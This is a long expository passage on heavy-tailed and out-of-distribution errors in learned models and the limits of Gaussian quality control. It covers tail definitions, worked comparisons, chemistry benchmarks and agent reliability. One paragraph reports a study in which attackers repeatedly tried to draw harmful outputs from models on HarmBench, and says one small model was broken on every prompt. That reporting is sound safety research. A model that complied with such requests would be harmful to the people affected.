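# Heavy-Tailed and Out-of-Distribution Errors in Learned Models, and the Limits of Gaussian Quality Control

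## Errors, distributions and tails

A learned model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a weather map or a question in English, and returns an output, such as a label, a forecast or an answer. Neural networks are the best-known kind. A model's error is the difference between its output and the correct value. On tasks where an answer either passes or fails, an error is a wrong output. Many models have small errors on most inputs and very large ones on a few, and errors can grow without warning on inputs unlike the examples used to fit the model.

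Engineers in other fields manage error with methods based on the normal distribution (the bell curve), such as control charts, which flag measurements too far from the average, and Six Sigma, a programme for reducing manufacturing defects. Under a normal distribution, the average and the typical spread determine how rare a deviation of any size is. Whether the same inference works for learned models depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

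### Fitting a model, and two sources of randomness

Fitting works by minimising an average. A developer collects $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct output $y_i$, and picks a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is (the squared difference, for instance). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, to make

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

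as small as it can. The distribution of inputs from which the examples came is the training distribution. Developers usually check the result on a test set: further examples from the same distribution, held back during fitting. Inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution. They may come from regions with no examples at all, and the average above contains no term for them.

Even on familiar inputs, an average loss only loosely limits the size of individual errors. A model with a mean squared loss of 1 over 1,000 examples could have an error of size 1 on every example, or it could be exactly right on 999 and have an error of about 32 on the other one.

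Errors vary partly because inputs vary. In a stochastic model, where the same input can give different outputs, they also vary from one run to the next. Language models usually work this way, since they draw each piece of text at random from a list of probabilities. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two effects with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Write $A(x,\varepsilon)$ for the score on question $x$ when the random draw is $\varepsilon$. Then

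$$\operatorname{Var}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big].$$

The total variance is the data variance (some questions are harder than others) plus the prediction variance (answers to one question differ).

A pass/fail task shows why the split between prediction variance and data variance matters. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing each time it runs on any input, while another always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Both fail 1% of the time and have a total variance of 0.0099. The first model's variance is all prediction variance, and taking the majority answer of several runs would remove nearly every failure. The second model's variance is all data variance, and rerunning it doesn't change which inputs fail.

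Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models, Wang found that prediction noise in the difference between two models' scores typically exceeds data noise. Similar models tend to do well and badly on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the data variance. The finding therefore does not mean that a single model's failures are mostly bad luck in sampling.

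### Light and heavy tails

The standard deviation $\sigma$ of a quantity is the square root of its average squared distance from the mean; its square is the variance. A normal distribution with mean $m$ has the density

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-(x-m)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which puts about 68% of values within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The usual reason for expecting it, as Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, explains, is the central limit theorem: many small, independent effects that add up give a roughly normal total. The diameter of a machined part is plausibly such a total. Nothing in the fitting procedure above makes the error of a neural network one.

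To compare distributions far from the mean, statisticians use the survival function $S(x)=P(X>x)$, the probability that a quantity exceeds a given value. For errors that can be positive or negative, $X$ is most usefully the size of the error. The tail is the behaviour of $S(x)$ at large $x$, and the yardstick is the exponential distribution. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every rate $\mu>0$,

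$$\limsup_{x\to\infty}\frac{S(x)}{e^{-\mu x}}=\infty .$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed by a wide margin, because its survival function shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. The exponential distribution is on the boundary and counts as light-tailed. Nair and colleagues warn that usage varies. Sornette, for example, applies "heavy tail" to power laws with infinite variance, a much smaller class.

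The two classes differ in how an unusually large total comes about. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, imagines polling 50 students. If their heights add up to about 300 feet, a good many of them are probably just over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one student probably has about a million. Test scores behave likewise: when a batch of light-tailed errors has a surprisingly bad average, many of the errors are somewhat worse than usual, and when the errors are heavy-tailed the likely culprit is a single enormous one. (Strictly, this holds for a slightly narrower class called subexponential, which takes in all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use.)

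Power laws are the best-known heavy tails. For large $x$ they satisfy $S(x)\approx c\,x^{-\alpha}$, where the exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index; a smaller index means a heavier tail. Doubling $x$ divides the probability by $2^\alpha$, whatever the starting value. With $\alpha=2$, errors above 20 are a quarter as common as errors above 10, and errors above 2,000 are a quarter as common as errors above 1,000. Under an exponential distribution, doubling $x$ squares the probability, so 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000, and then 1 in 100 million after a second doubling. Some authors instead quote the exponent of the density, which is $\alpha+1$. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* does this, so its thresholds for the exponent are all one higher than those given here.

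The tail index determines which averages exist. The $r$-th moment of a positive quantity, the mean of $X^r$, equals $\int_0^\infty r\,x^{r-1}S(x)\,dx$. For a power law the integrand behaves like $x^{r-1-\alpha}$ at large $x$, and its integral is infinite whenever $r\ge\alpha$, a result that *Economic Networks* (2022) includes for every distribution with such a tail. So:

| Tail index | What is infinite |
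|---|---|
| 1 or less | the mean, and every higher moment |
| 2 or less | the variance |
| 3 or less | the third moment, on which the usual measure of skewness rests |
| 4 or less | the fourth moment, on which kurtosis and the reliability of a measured variance rest |

Any real sample has a finite average, even when the distribution's mean is infinite. Newman interprets an infinite mean as meaning that the average is modest in most samples and occasionally huge, so the figure from one sample is a poor guide to the next. The measured standard deviation can be unstable in the same way even when the true variance is finite. With an index between 2 and 4, the variance measured from a sample itself has infinite variance. It converges so slowly that *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats it as uninformative when the third moment is also infinite. An alarm threshold set at some multiple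 of a measured standard deviation is therefore unstable too.

Not all heavy-tailed distributions are power laws. The log-normal distribution (of a quantity whose logarithm is normal) and the stretched exponential (with a survival function like $e^{-x^c}$ with $c<1$) are heavy-tailed, but all their moments are finite.

### The same variance with two different tails

Student's t distribution gives a clean comparison with the normal. It is symmetric and bell-shaped, and it has one parameter, the degrees of freedom $\nu$. Its survival function falls as $x^{-\nu}$, as *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes, so its tail index is simply $\nu$. Its variance is $\nu/(\nu-2)$ when $\nu>2$. With $\nu=4$ the variance is 2, and dividing the variable by $\sqrt2$ gives it the variance of a standard normal. The general distribution function in Shaw (2011), in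 *Risk, VaR, CVaR and their associated Portfolio Optimizations*, then reduces to a short formula for the chance of landing more than $k$ standard deviations from the mean, on either side:

$$P(|X|>k\sigma)=1-\tfrac32u+\tfrac12u^3,\qquad u=\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2+2}} .$$

| Distance from the mean | Normal | Student t, $\nu=4$, same variance | Ratio, t to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1 standard deviation | 0.317 | 0.230 | 0.73 |
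| more than 2 | 0.0455 | 0.0474 | 1.04 |
| more than 3 | 0.0027 | 0.0132 | 4.9 |
| more than 6 | 0.000000002 | 0.00106 | about 540,000 |

The heavy-tailed variable falls within one standard deviation of its mean 77% of the time, against 68% for the normal. *Variation comparison between infinitely divisible distributions and the normal distribution* (2023) proves that the t distribution is more likely than the normal to fall within this range for every whole number of degrees of freedom from 3 up. Within two standard deviations, the probabilities are almost the same. Shaw, writing about financial losses, points out that an analyst who looks only casually at ordinary fluctuations could judge the normal model adequate or even cautious.

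In a test on 1,000 inputs, the normal model predicts about 46 errors beyond two standard deviations and the t model about 47. Beyond three, the normal model predicts about 3 and the t model about 13, a gap that a careful tester would notice. Beyond six, the t model predicts one error in the test, while the normal model predicts one in about 500 million inputs. In quality control, control charts conventionally set their alarm thresholds at three standard deviations, which determines the average run length (the expected number of plotted points until an alarm), and Six Sigma is named after six standard deviations.

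Heavy-tailed and normal distributions differ in the severity of rare losses as well as their frequency. In Shaw's figures, a normal variable exceeds a loss of 3.72 standard deviations once in 10,000 draws, and the average loss in those cases is only slightly higher, at 3.96. For the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the threshold is 9.22 standard deviations and the average loss beyond it is 12.3.

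### High variance, skewness and outliers

Heavy tails are often confused with high variance and skewness. Variance depends on a variable's scale, but rescaling doesn't change whether the variable is heavy-tailed. A normal variable with a standard deviation of a million is light-tailed, and the t variable in the table stays heavy-tailed when divided by a thousand. Skewness measures asymmetry. The exponential distribution is strongly skewed but light-tailed, while the t distribution is symmetric and heavy-tailed.

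A distribution without heavy tails can still produce points many standard deviations from the mean, which most people would take as evidence of a heavy tail. In *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails*, Klebanov and Volchenkova (2018) show this with simulations. They drew 500 points from a mixture of two uniform distributions, one from −0.1 to 0.1 (with weight 71/75) and the other from −1 to 1 (with weight 4/75). No value can fall outside the wider interval, yet at least six points (1.2%) were more than five standard deviations from the mean. They then mixed two normal distributions in the same proportions, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and again saw many points beyond five standard deviations. A learned model with small errors on most inputs and larger ones on a hard minority could easily produce errors of this kind.

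The normal mixture has a 1.1% chance of exceeding five standard deviations, compared with 0.2% for the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. However, the t variable is about 300 times as likely as the mixture to exceed 20 standard deviations.

Klebanov and Volchenkova conclude that outliers and heavy tails are, if anything, inversely related. That is too strong as a general rule, because it rests on counting points beyond a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Their own theorem shows the weakness of this count. For a broad class of distributions with infinite variance, the sample standard deviation keeps growing with the sample size, so the share of points beyond any fixed multiple of it tends to zero. They are right, however, that a handful of extreme errors shows that a normal model is wrong without showing that the tail is heavy. Only the rate at which the survival function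 falls over a wide range of error sizes is evidence of a heavy tail.

### Bounded quantities

Taken strictly, the definition excludes most quantities anyone can measure. If a quantity has a largest possible value, its survival function is zero beyond that value and all its moments are finite, so it is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which are learned models that score a language model's outputs. A reward model that accepts only inputs of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its error has a maximum. The paper calls a distribution "effectively heavy-tailed" if it takes on sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

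*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) shows that recorded war casualties lie so far below their upper limit, the world's population, that the bounded distribution and an unbounded power law are practically indistinguishable in the data. The bound makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on where the bound lies. For example, a power law with index ½ that starts at 1 and is truncated at a maximum $H$ has a mean of exactly $\sqrt H$, which is 1,000 if the maximum is a million and 10,000 if it is 100 million. The largest of 100 observations will typically be around 10,000 in either case, so it is hard to tell from the sample which maximum applies.

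Calling errors effectively heavy-tailed over the observed range means that, over the range of errors that matter and have been observed, larger errors become rarer more slowly than an exponential distribution would allow. This description does not establish which heavy-tailed distribution applies or how errors behave beyond the largest observation. Sornette shows that a stretched exponential can approximate a power law as closely as one likes on any finite interval, although the two differ in which moments exist. Any estimate beyond the largest observation needs further assumptions, such as those of extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample.

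Whether errors have a heavy tail also depends on how they are scored. A single pass/fail result is either 0 or 1, so it has no heavy tail, but the harm from a failure can have one. Logarithmic loss grows without limit as the model's stated probability for the correct answer approaches zero, even though that probability always lies between 0 and 1.

The case for or against normal-distribution methods thus depends on three questions. How are the errors of learned models distributed on inputs like those in training? What can we infer about errors on inputs unlike those in training? Given the answers to the first two, which methods for estimating or limiting rare, severe failures still work?

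## Why errors are often heavy-tailed on familiar inputs

The training distribution mixes easy inputs with hard ones and common kinds of input with rare ones. Largely because of this variety, a model's errors can be heavy-tailed on inputs like its training examples, even when its errors on any single kind of input are nearly Gaussian. Extreme input values can also produce heavy tails, as can small errors that build up over many steps. Measured tails range from very heavy to nearly Gaussian, depending on the model and the data.

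### Mixing easy and hard inputs

Suppose a model's error $E$ on any given input is normal with mean zero, but its variance $V$ differs between inputs. Across all inputs, the density of the error is then a weighted average of normal densities, known as a scale mixture:

$$p(e)=\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\,e^{-e^2/2v}\,g(v)\,dv,$$

where $g$ is the density of $V$. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, takes $g$ to be an inverse-gamma density, a common choice for modelling variances. With both of its parameters equal to $\nu/2$, this density is proportional to $v^{-\nu/2-1}e^{-\nu/2v}$. Inserting it and collecting powers of $v$ gives

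$$p(e)\;\propto\;\int_0^\infty v^{-(\nu+1)/2-1}\,e^{-(\nu+e^2)/2v}\,dv\;\propto\;\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{\nu}\Big)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The substitution $w=(\nu+e^2)/2v$ moves everything that depends on $e$ outside the integral, and the result is the Student t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. The errors therefore have tail index $\nu$, twice the variances' index of $\nu/2$, because the size of an error grows with the square root of the variance.

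For other distributions of difficulty there is a simple criterion. A normal error with variance $v$ has $\operatorname{E}[e^{tE}]=e^{t^2v/2}$, so over all inputs

$$\operatorname{E}\big[e^{tE}\big]=\operatorname{E}\big[e^{t^2V/2}\big].$$

A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed exactly when $\operatorname{E}[e^{tX}]$ is infinite for every positive $t$. The errors are therefore heavy-tailed if and only if the variances are. If the variance has a maximum, the errors are light-tailed, as with the mixtures of two normals that Klebanov and Volchenkova simulated. They still aren't normal if the variance differs between inputs, because their kurtosis (the mean fourth power of the error divided by its squared variance) is $3\operatorname{E}[V^2]/\operatorname{E}[V]^2$, which is then greater than the normal distribution's 3. Even with a maximum variance, if the hardest inputs have thousands of times the typical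 variance, the errors can be effectively heavy-tailed over the whole range that a test covers.

### Measured errors in chemistry and elsewhere

Some of the earlier careful measurements of error shapes come from chemistry, where learned models can be compared with established physical approximations. Pernot, Huang and Savin (2021), in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, studied predictions of the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. They compared SLATM-L2, a learned model fitted to 1,000 molecules, with MP2, a standard quantum-chemistry approximation. They measured the errors of both against a more accurate calculation that requires more computation. They tested the learned model on the remaining 6,211 molecules.

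| Error (kcal/mol) | SLATM-L2 (learned) | MP2 (physical approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| Root mean squared error | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Size exceeded by 5% of errors | 4.7 | 3.35 |
| Share of errors below 1 | 65% | 46% |
| Kurtosis | 29 | 3.3 |

The learned model has a slightly lower mean absolute error, the usual measure in the field, than MP2. It has more errors below 1 kcal/mol, but also more above roughly 3 kcal/mol. When errors are normally distributed around zero, the root mean squared error is always about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, and either figure determines how common errors of any size are. Ranking models by mean absolute error works in that case, but it can fail when their error distributions have different shapes. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives a simple example in which one model makes 100 errors of size 2, while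 another makes 95 of size 0.5 and 5 of size 30. The second model has a slightly lower mean absolute error (1.975 versus 2) but a much higher root mean squared error (6.7 versus 2).

In his 2024 study, Pernot fitted error distributions for nine test sets of chemical and physical properties, with between 2,000 and 14,000 predictions in each. The fitted degrees of freedom ran from 0.78 to 10. Six of the nine were below 4, where a measured variance is unreliable, and two were below 2, where the variance is infinite. (The curve fitted well everywhere except on the set that gave 0.78.)

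We can also test the scale-mixture explanation on these data, because each prediction came with a stated uncertainty, the model's estimate of the standard deviation of its error. If errors were normal with the stated variances, their tail index would be twice that of the variances. In all nine sets it was lower. In one set, the stated variances implied an index of about 62, which is practically normal, but the errors had an index of 2.75. Dividing each error by its stated uncertainty made the tail lighter in seven sets but rarely made it normal. The differences in difficulty that the stated uncertainties capture therefore explain only part of the tail. Either the uncertainties don't reflect other differences in difficulty, or errors aren't normal even on equally difficult inputs.

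Heavy tails also undermine the usual checks on stated uncertainties. One check compares the mean squared error with the mean stated variance. Another divides each error by its stated uncertainty and tests whether the squares of these scaled errors average 1. Both checks follow from the same assumption, but five of Pernot's nine sets passed one and failed the other. Pernot also simulated sets of 5,000 errors with perfectly calibrated uncertainties and computed 95% confidence intervals for these statistics. When the scaled errors followed a t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, the intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

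Pernot then examined 33 more datasets, in which random forests (averages of many decision trees) predicted properties of materials. In more than five-sixths of them, the squared errors were skewed beyond his threshold for a problematic tail. This is good evidence against normality but weaker evidence of heavy tails, since squared errors from a light-tailed mixture can also be strongly skewed.

More recent work extends the pattern beyond chemistry, though with cruder measurements. *TailedTS* (2026) reports heavy-tailed residuals (the differences between observed and predicted values) on four standard time-series datasets covering electricity, road traffic, air quality and weather. The histograms are nearly straight on log-log axes, as a power law's would be, but so are those of many log-normal distributions over a limited range. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds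 root mean squared errors well above mean absolute errors for house prices and household electricity use, a gap that could come from heavy tails or from just a few outliers.

### Pass/fail tasks

On a pass/fail task, the number of attempts before a model first succeeds can be heavy-tailed. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$. But researchers who averaged over many problems repeatedly found a power law in $k$. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) traced the power law to variation in $p$ between problems.

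Let $f(p)$ be the density of success probabilities across problems. The average chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $\int_0^1(1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$. When $k$ is large, only problems with $p$ near zero contribute, and for them $(1-p)^k\approx e^{-kp}$. If $f(p)\approx C\,p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, the average becomes

$$\int_0^\infty C\,p^{\,b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. Two theorems make this precise. They concern the negative logarithm of the average success rate after $k$ attempts, which for large $k$ is nearly equal to the average failure rate.

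- If $f(p)=C\,p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, apart from a term that vanishes faster by some power of $p$, the negative log success rate behaves like $C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$ for large $k$.
- Conversely, if the negative log success rate behaves like $A\,k^{-b}$, then under mild regularity conditions $f(p)$ behaves like $\frac{A}{\Gamma(b)}\,p^{\,b-1}$ near zero.

So the average follows a power law exactly when the density $f$ of success probabilities follows one near zero. The number of attempts needed is then light-tailed for each problem but has tail index $b$ across all problems. Even a density that is flat near zero meets this condition, with $b=1$, and the mean number of attempts needed is then infinite.

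Schaeffer and colleagues checked the account against two existing datasets. In one, the Pythia language models (a family of small open models) attempted 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. In the other, attackers repeatedly tried to get several commercial and open models to comply with 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, so a "success" was a harmful output. In both, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The distribution of single-attempt success rates had a tail close to a power law near zero, and a three-parameter distribution fitted the rates well. The third parameter, a cap on the success rate, was essential because, for many of the models, only 1% or 10% of attempts succeeded on even the easiest items.

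Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was the exception. Attackers broke through on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts with success rates near zero, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The theory also predicts this. The fits are least reliable at the extreme end of the tail, because no experiment with 10,000 attempts per problem can distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero. The distribution's shape below about 1 in 10,000 therefore comes from the fitted curve.

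This example extends the earlier comparison from two models to three, each of which fails on 1% of runs overall. Model A again has a 1% chance of failing on any given input. Model B fails half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the others. Model C's failure probability follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.01 and 0.99, so it is very close to zero on most inputs but can be anywhere up to 1 on a few. The table gives the chance that every run on a randomly chosen input fails.

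| Number of runs | A: evenly spread | B: concentrated | C: power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0051 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0025 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0010 |

A test that runs each input once cannot distinguish the models. If correct answers can be recognised, one retry removes 99% of A's failures but only about half of B's or C's. After ten runs, few of B's failures remain, while C still has a tenth of its original failures.

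### Rare kinds of input

Some inputs are hard simply because the training data contain few like them. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, work out how often this happens when kinds of input follow a power law. Let the $i$-th most common kind have probability $p_i\propto i^{-a}$. (The exponent $a$ relates frequency to rank and is not a tail index.) In a training set of $m$ examples, the expected share belonging to kinds that occur exactly once is

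$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{m-1}\;\approx\;C_a\,m^{1/a-1}.$$

The same sum is the probability that the last example is of a kind absent from all the others, so it also measures how often a new input will be of an unseen kind. With $a=1.5$ it shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$, so a thousand times more data reduces it tenfold. With $a=1.1$ the same increase doesn't quite halve it. Cao and colleagues measured exponents for word frequencies of about 0.9 in Wikipedia text, 1.1 in short stories and 1.5 in computer programs. They suggest that concepts are similarly distributed, so a larger training set would always contain new rare ones.

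Rarity could produce heavy-tailed errors in a model that learns one number for each kind by averaging noisy examples. With $n$ examples of a kind and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the error has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If $a=1.5$ and there are $m=10^6$ examples in total, about 5% of new inputs belong to kinds with fewer than 100 expected examples, and about 1% to kinds with fewer than one. The chance that a new input belongs to a kind with fewer than $n$ expected examples is roughly proportional to $(n/m)^{1-1/a}$. The variances therefore follow a power law with index $1-1/a$, and the errors follow one with index $2-2/a$, which is ⅔ here, up to sizes near $\sigma$. Over that range, errors ten times larger are only 4.6 times rarer.

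Real networks share what they learn between kinds, so this calculation overstates the effect. The molecular-energy study by Pernot and colleagues partly tests the rare-kind account. Adding 350 randomly chosen molecules to the 1,000 used for fitting reduced the mean absolute error from 1.26 to 0.95 but raised the kurtosis from 29 to 46, as expected, because random additions are mostly common kinds. Adding 350 molecules with unusually large errors instead reduced the kurtosis to 8, although this also removed those molecules from the test set. Rarity alone doesn't make an input hard. The original model did well on all the molecules with the most double bonds and rings, even though all but one of their chemical compositions were missing from its training data.

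### Extreme values within the inputs

Even a model as simple as linear regression can have heavy-tailed errors if its inputs contain extreme values. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) analyses a model that predicts an output as a weighted sum of $D$ features, the numbers that make up an input. The model is fitted by minimising an average loss, which is called empirical risk minimisation. The features are independent and have tail index $\alpha<2$, so their variance is infinite. The true weights and the output noise are light-tailed, so any heavy tail in the errors must come from the features.

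The prediction error (leaving out noise in the test output itself) is the sum over features of the feature's value times the error in its fitted weight. When $D$ is large, this sum has the same tail index $\alpha$ as the features. Its scale depends on $\kappa$, the number of training examples per feature. For large $\kappa$:

| | Heavy-tailed features | Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of the error | proportional to $\kappa^{-1/\alpha}$ | proportional to $\kappa^{-1/2}$ |
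| Chance of an error above a fixed size | proportional to $1/\kappa$ | exponentially small in $\kappa$ |

With $\alpha=1$, ten times as much data cuts the median error tenfold, compared with about threefold for Gaussian features. But if 1% of errors were unacceptably large before, 0.1% still are, whereas with Gaussian features the same increase in data would reduce that 1% to less than one in a quadrillion. Someone who tracks only the median error would therefore wrongly conclude that heavy-tailed features make learning easier.

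Extreme values cause both effects. A training example with a huge value in one feature lets the model estimate that feature's weight very precisely, so typical errors shrink quickly. A new input may have a huge value in a different feature, which magnifies any remaining error in that feature's weight.

The paper also analyses Bayes-optimal prediction, the best possible given the training data and full knowledge of how they arose, and finds that the chance of a large error still falls only as $1/\kappa$. A better fitting procedure therefore doesn't remove the problem. The derivations use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed closely with them. The result relies on the strong assumption of infinite variance, and does not cover features with only moderately heavy tails or models that limit extreme inputs before using them.

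### Errors that compound

Many models run in steps, and each output becomes part of the next input. A weather model advances its forecast a few hours at a time, and a language model adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text so far. If each step multiplies the error by an independent random factor, the logarithm of the error is a sum of random terms. By the central limit theorem, that sum is roughly normal, so the error is roughly log-normal and therefore heavy-tailed.

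Errors can have a power-law tail even when they usually shrink. Suppose that at each step the existing error is multiplied by 2 with probability 0.2 or by ½ with probability 0.8, and then a small new error is added. A 1973 theorem by Harry Kesten gives the long-run tail index as the positive $\alpha$ for which this multiplier, raised to the power $\alpha$, has an average of 1. Here $0.2\times2^2+0.8\times(\tfrac12)^2=1$, so the index is 2 and the variance is infinite. Large errors arise from unlucky runs of doublings. In practice, physical limits or corrections from new observations cut off the tail at some point.

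For language models, Cao and colleagues measured error accumulation through entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In models ranging from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters, entropy rose steadily as the models generated text, while their average loss on human-written text stayed flat or fell slightly. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a model occasionally produces a token it barely saw in training, and the unfamiliar context then derails what follows. If so, accumulation should fall with scale about as slowly as the share of rare tokens does. The results matched this prediction, with larger models hardly better on stories and Wikipedia text and moderately better on programs. However, three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, and most of the models had not been trained to follow instructions. Such training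 lowers entropy, in the largest models by too much, and raises the loss on human-written text.

Errors also compound in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a database. If each step independently has a 1% chance of ruining the task, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. If all failures were like this, success would depend only on luck and the length of the task, so equally long tasks would have similar success rates. Running the same tasks repeatedly shows how closely agents fit this pattern.

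A common measure of reliability is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at a task. If the runs are independent, this is the $k$-th power of the agent's success rate on that task, though *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that runs often depend on one another, which causes deviations. When tasks differ in difficulty, the average of this probability across tasks is higher than the $k$-th power of the average success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on a task making up three quarters of its work and 80% of the time on another making up the rest, for an average of 35%. If one task is drawn from this mix and attempted repeatedly, the probability of three successes in a row is 13%, compared with 4% if the agent's success rate were 35% on both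 tasks. The probability of ten failures in a row is 8% instead of 1.3%.

Recent measurements show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each data-analysis task. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved as many tasks on all three attempts as it solved at least once, so it solved each task every time or never. Other agents were erratic on the same group. In another group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts and the best agent solved only 11% of them that consistently, which the paper attributes to failures that recur on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) scored consistency by averaging $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the success rate on a task. The score is 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if each task succeeds half the time. The paper combined this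 score with measures of robustness and predictability, and found across 15 models that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

### Tail weight differs between networks

None of these mechanisms determines how heavy a tail will be. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) fits tails for 36 networks that process images, sound or text. A network represents each input internally as a list of numbers, and the paper classifies inputs by comparing these lists with the average for each class. It measures how far individual inputs stray from their own class average in the direction of a rival class, rather than measuring errors directly. An input that strays far enough is misclassified.

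The fitted exponents ran from 3.7 to 22. They describe the density, so the tail indices are one lower, from about 2.7, which is a very heavy tail, to about 21, which is close to normal. Even so, a Student t variable with 20 degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 20, exceeds six standard deviations about 1,800 times as often as a normal variable.

A theory that treated the deviations as normal predicted an average accuracy of 73%, but the true figure was 67%, and networks with heavier tails needed larger corrections. Yet within two model families, the more accurate networks tended to have heavier tails. In the DINOv3 family of image models, the tail exponent fell from 19.3 in the smallest model to 4.5 in the largest, while accuracy rose from 71% to 86%. The Qwen3 language models showed the same trend. Tail weight also varied between layers of the same network, so a tail measured on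 one network or layer is a poor guide to another. In the largest Qwen3 model, the exponent was 11.4 three layers before the end and 98.5, which is practically normal, at the last layer, where accuracy was lower.

### Heavy-tailed noise during training

The machine-learning literature also uses "heavy-tailed" to describe gradient noise, which is different from prediction error. Training adjusts a network's parameters using a gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and estimates it from a small random batch of examples. Gradient noise is the difference between that estimate and the gradient over all the data. *Open Problem* (2026) calls heavy-tailed gradient noise ubiquitous, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measures it during the training of a small language model. Both papers study how quickly different training algorithms converge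 under this noise.

Such noise does not imply that the finished model has heavy-tailed errors, so evidence about the error tail has to come from the errors themselves. In linear regression with squared loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its error times its input, so large inputs can make gradients heavy-tailed while the errors stay normally distributed. Heavy-tailed randomness in training also does not necessarily harm the result. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes an experiment that added random disturbances to a small image classifier's parameters during training, and heavier-tailed disturbances gave better accuracy on test images.

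## Why test results do not fix behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The measurements described so far come from inputs like the training examples. It is tempting to call a model's error distribution "undefined" anywhere else. More precisely, an error distribution belongs to a pair, a model and a distribution of inputs, so it doesn't exist until someone names both. For a model $f$, correct answers $g$ and an input distribution $Q$, the survival function of the error is

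$$S_Q(t)=P_{x\sim Q}\big(|f(x)-g(x)|>t\big).$$

Changing $Q$ can change this function completely even if the model stays the same. A model that gets every daytime photograph right and every night photograph wrong has an error rate of 1% if night photographs make up 1% of its inputs, and 50% if they make up half. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as an average loss over a specified distribution of inputs outside the training range. Specifying $Q$ in this way determines the model's error distribution, but a test on the old inputs measured the error distribution for a different $Q$.

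### Functions that agree on the data

The argument that test results leave behaviour elsewhere open has two premises:

1. Fitting and testing both use averages over inputs from the training distribution.
2. Two functions can agree on all of those inputs and differ on others.

Two such functions have the same training loss and the same test score, so neither number can show which of them is right elsewhere.

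Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with the sine function and a polynomial that approximates it,

$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

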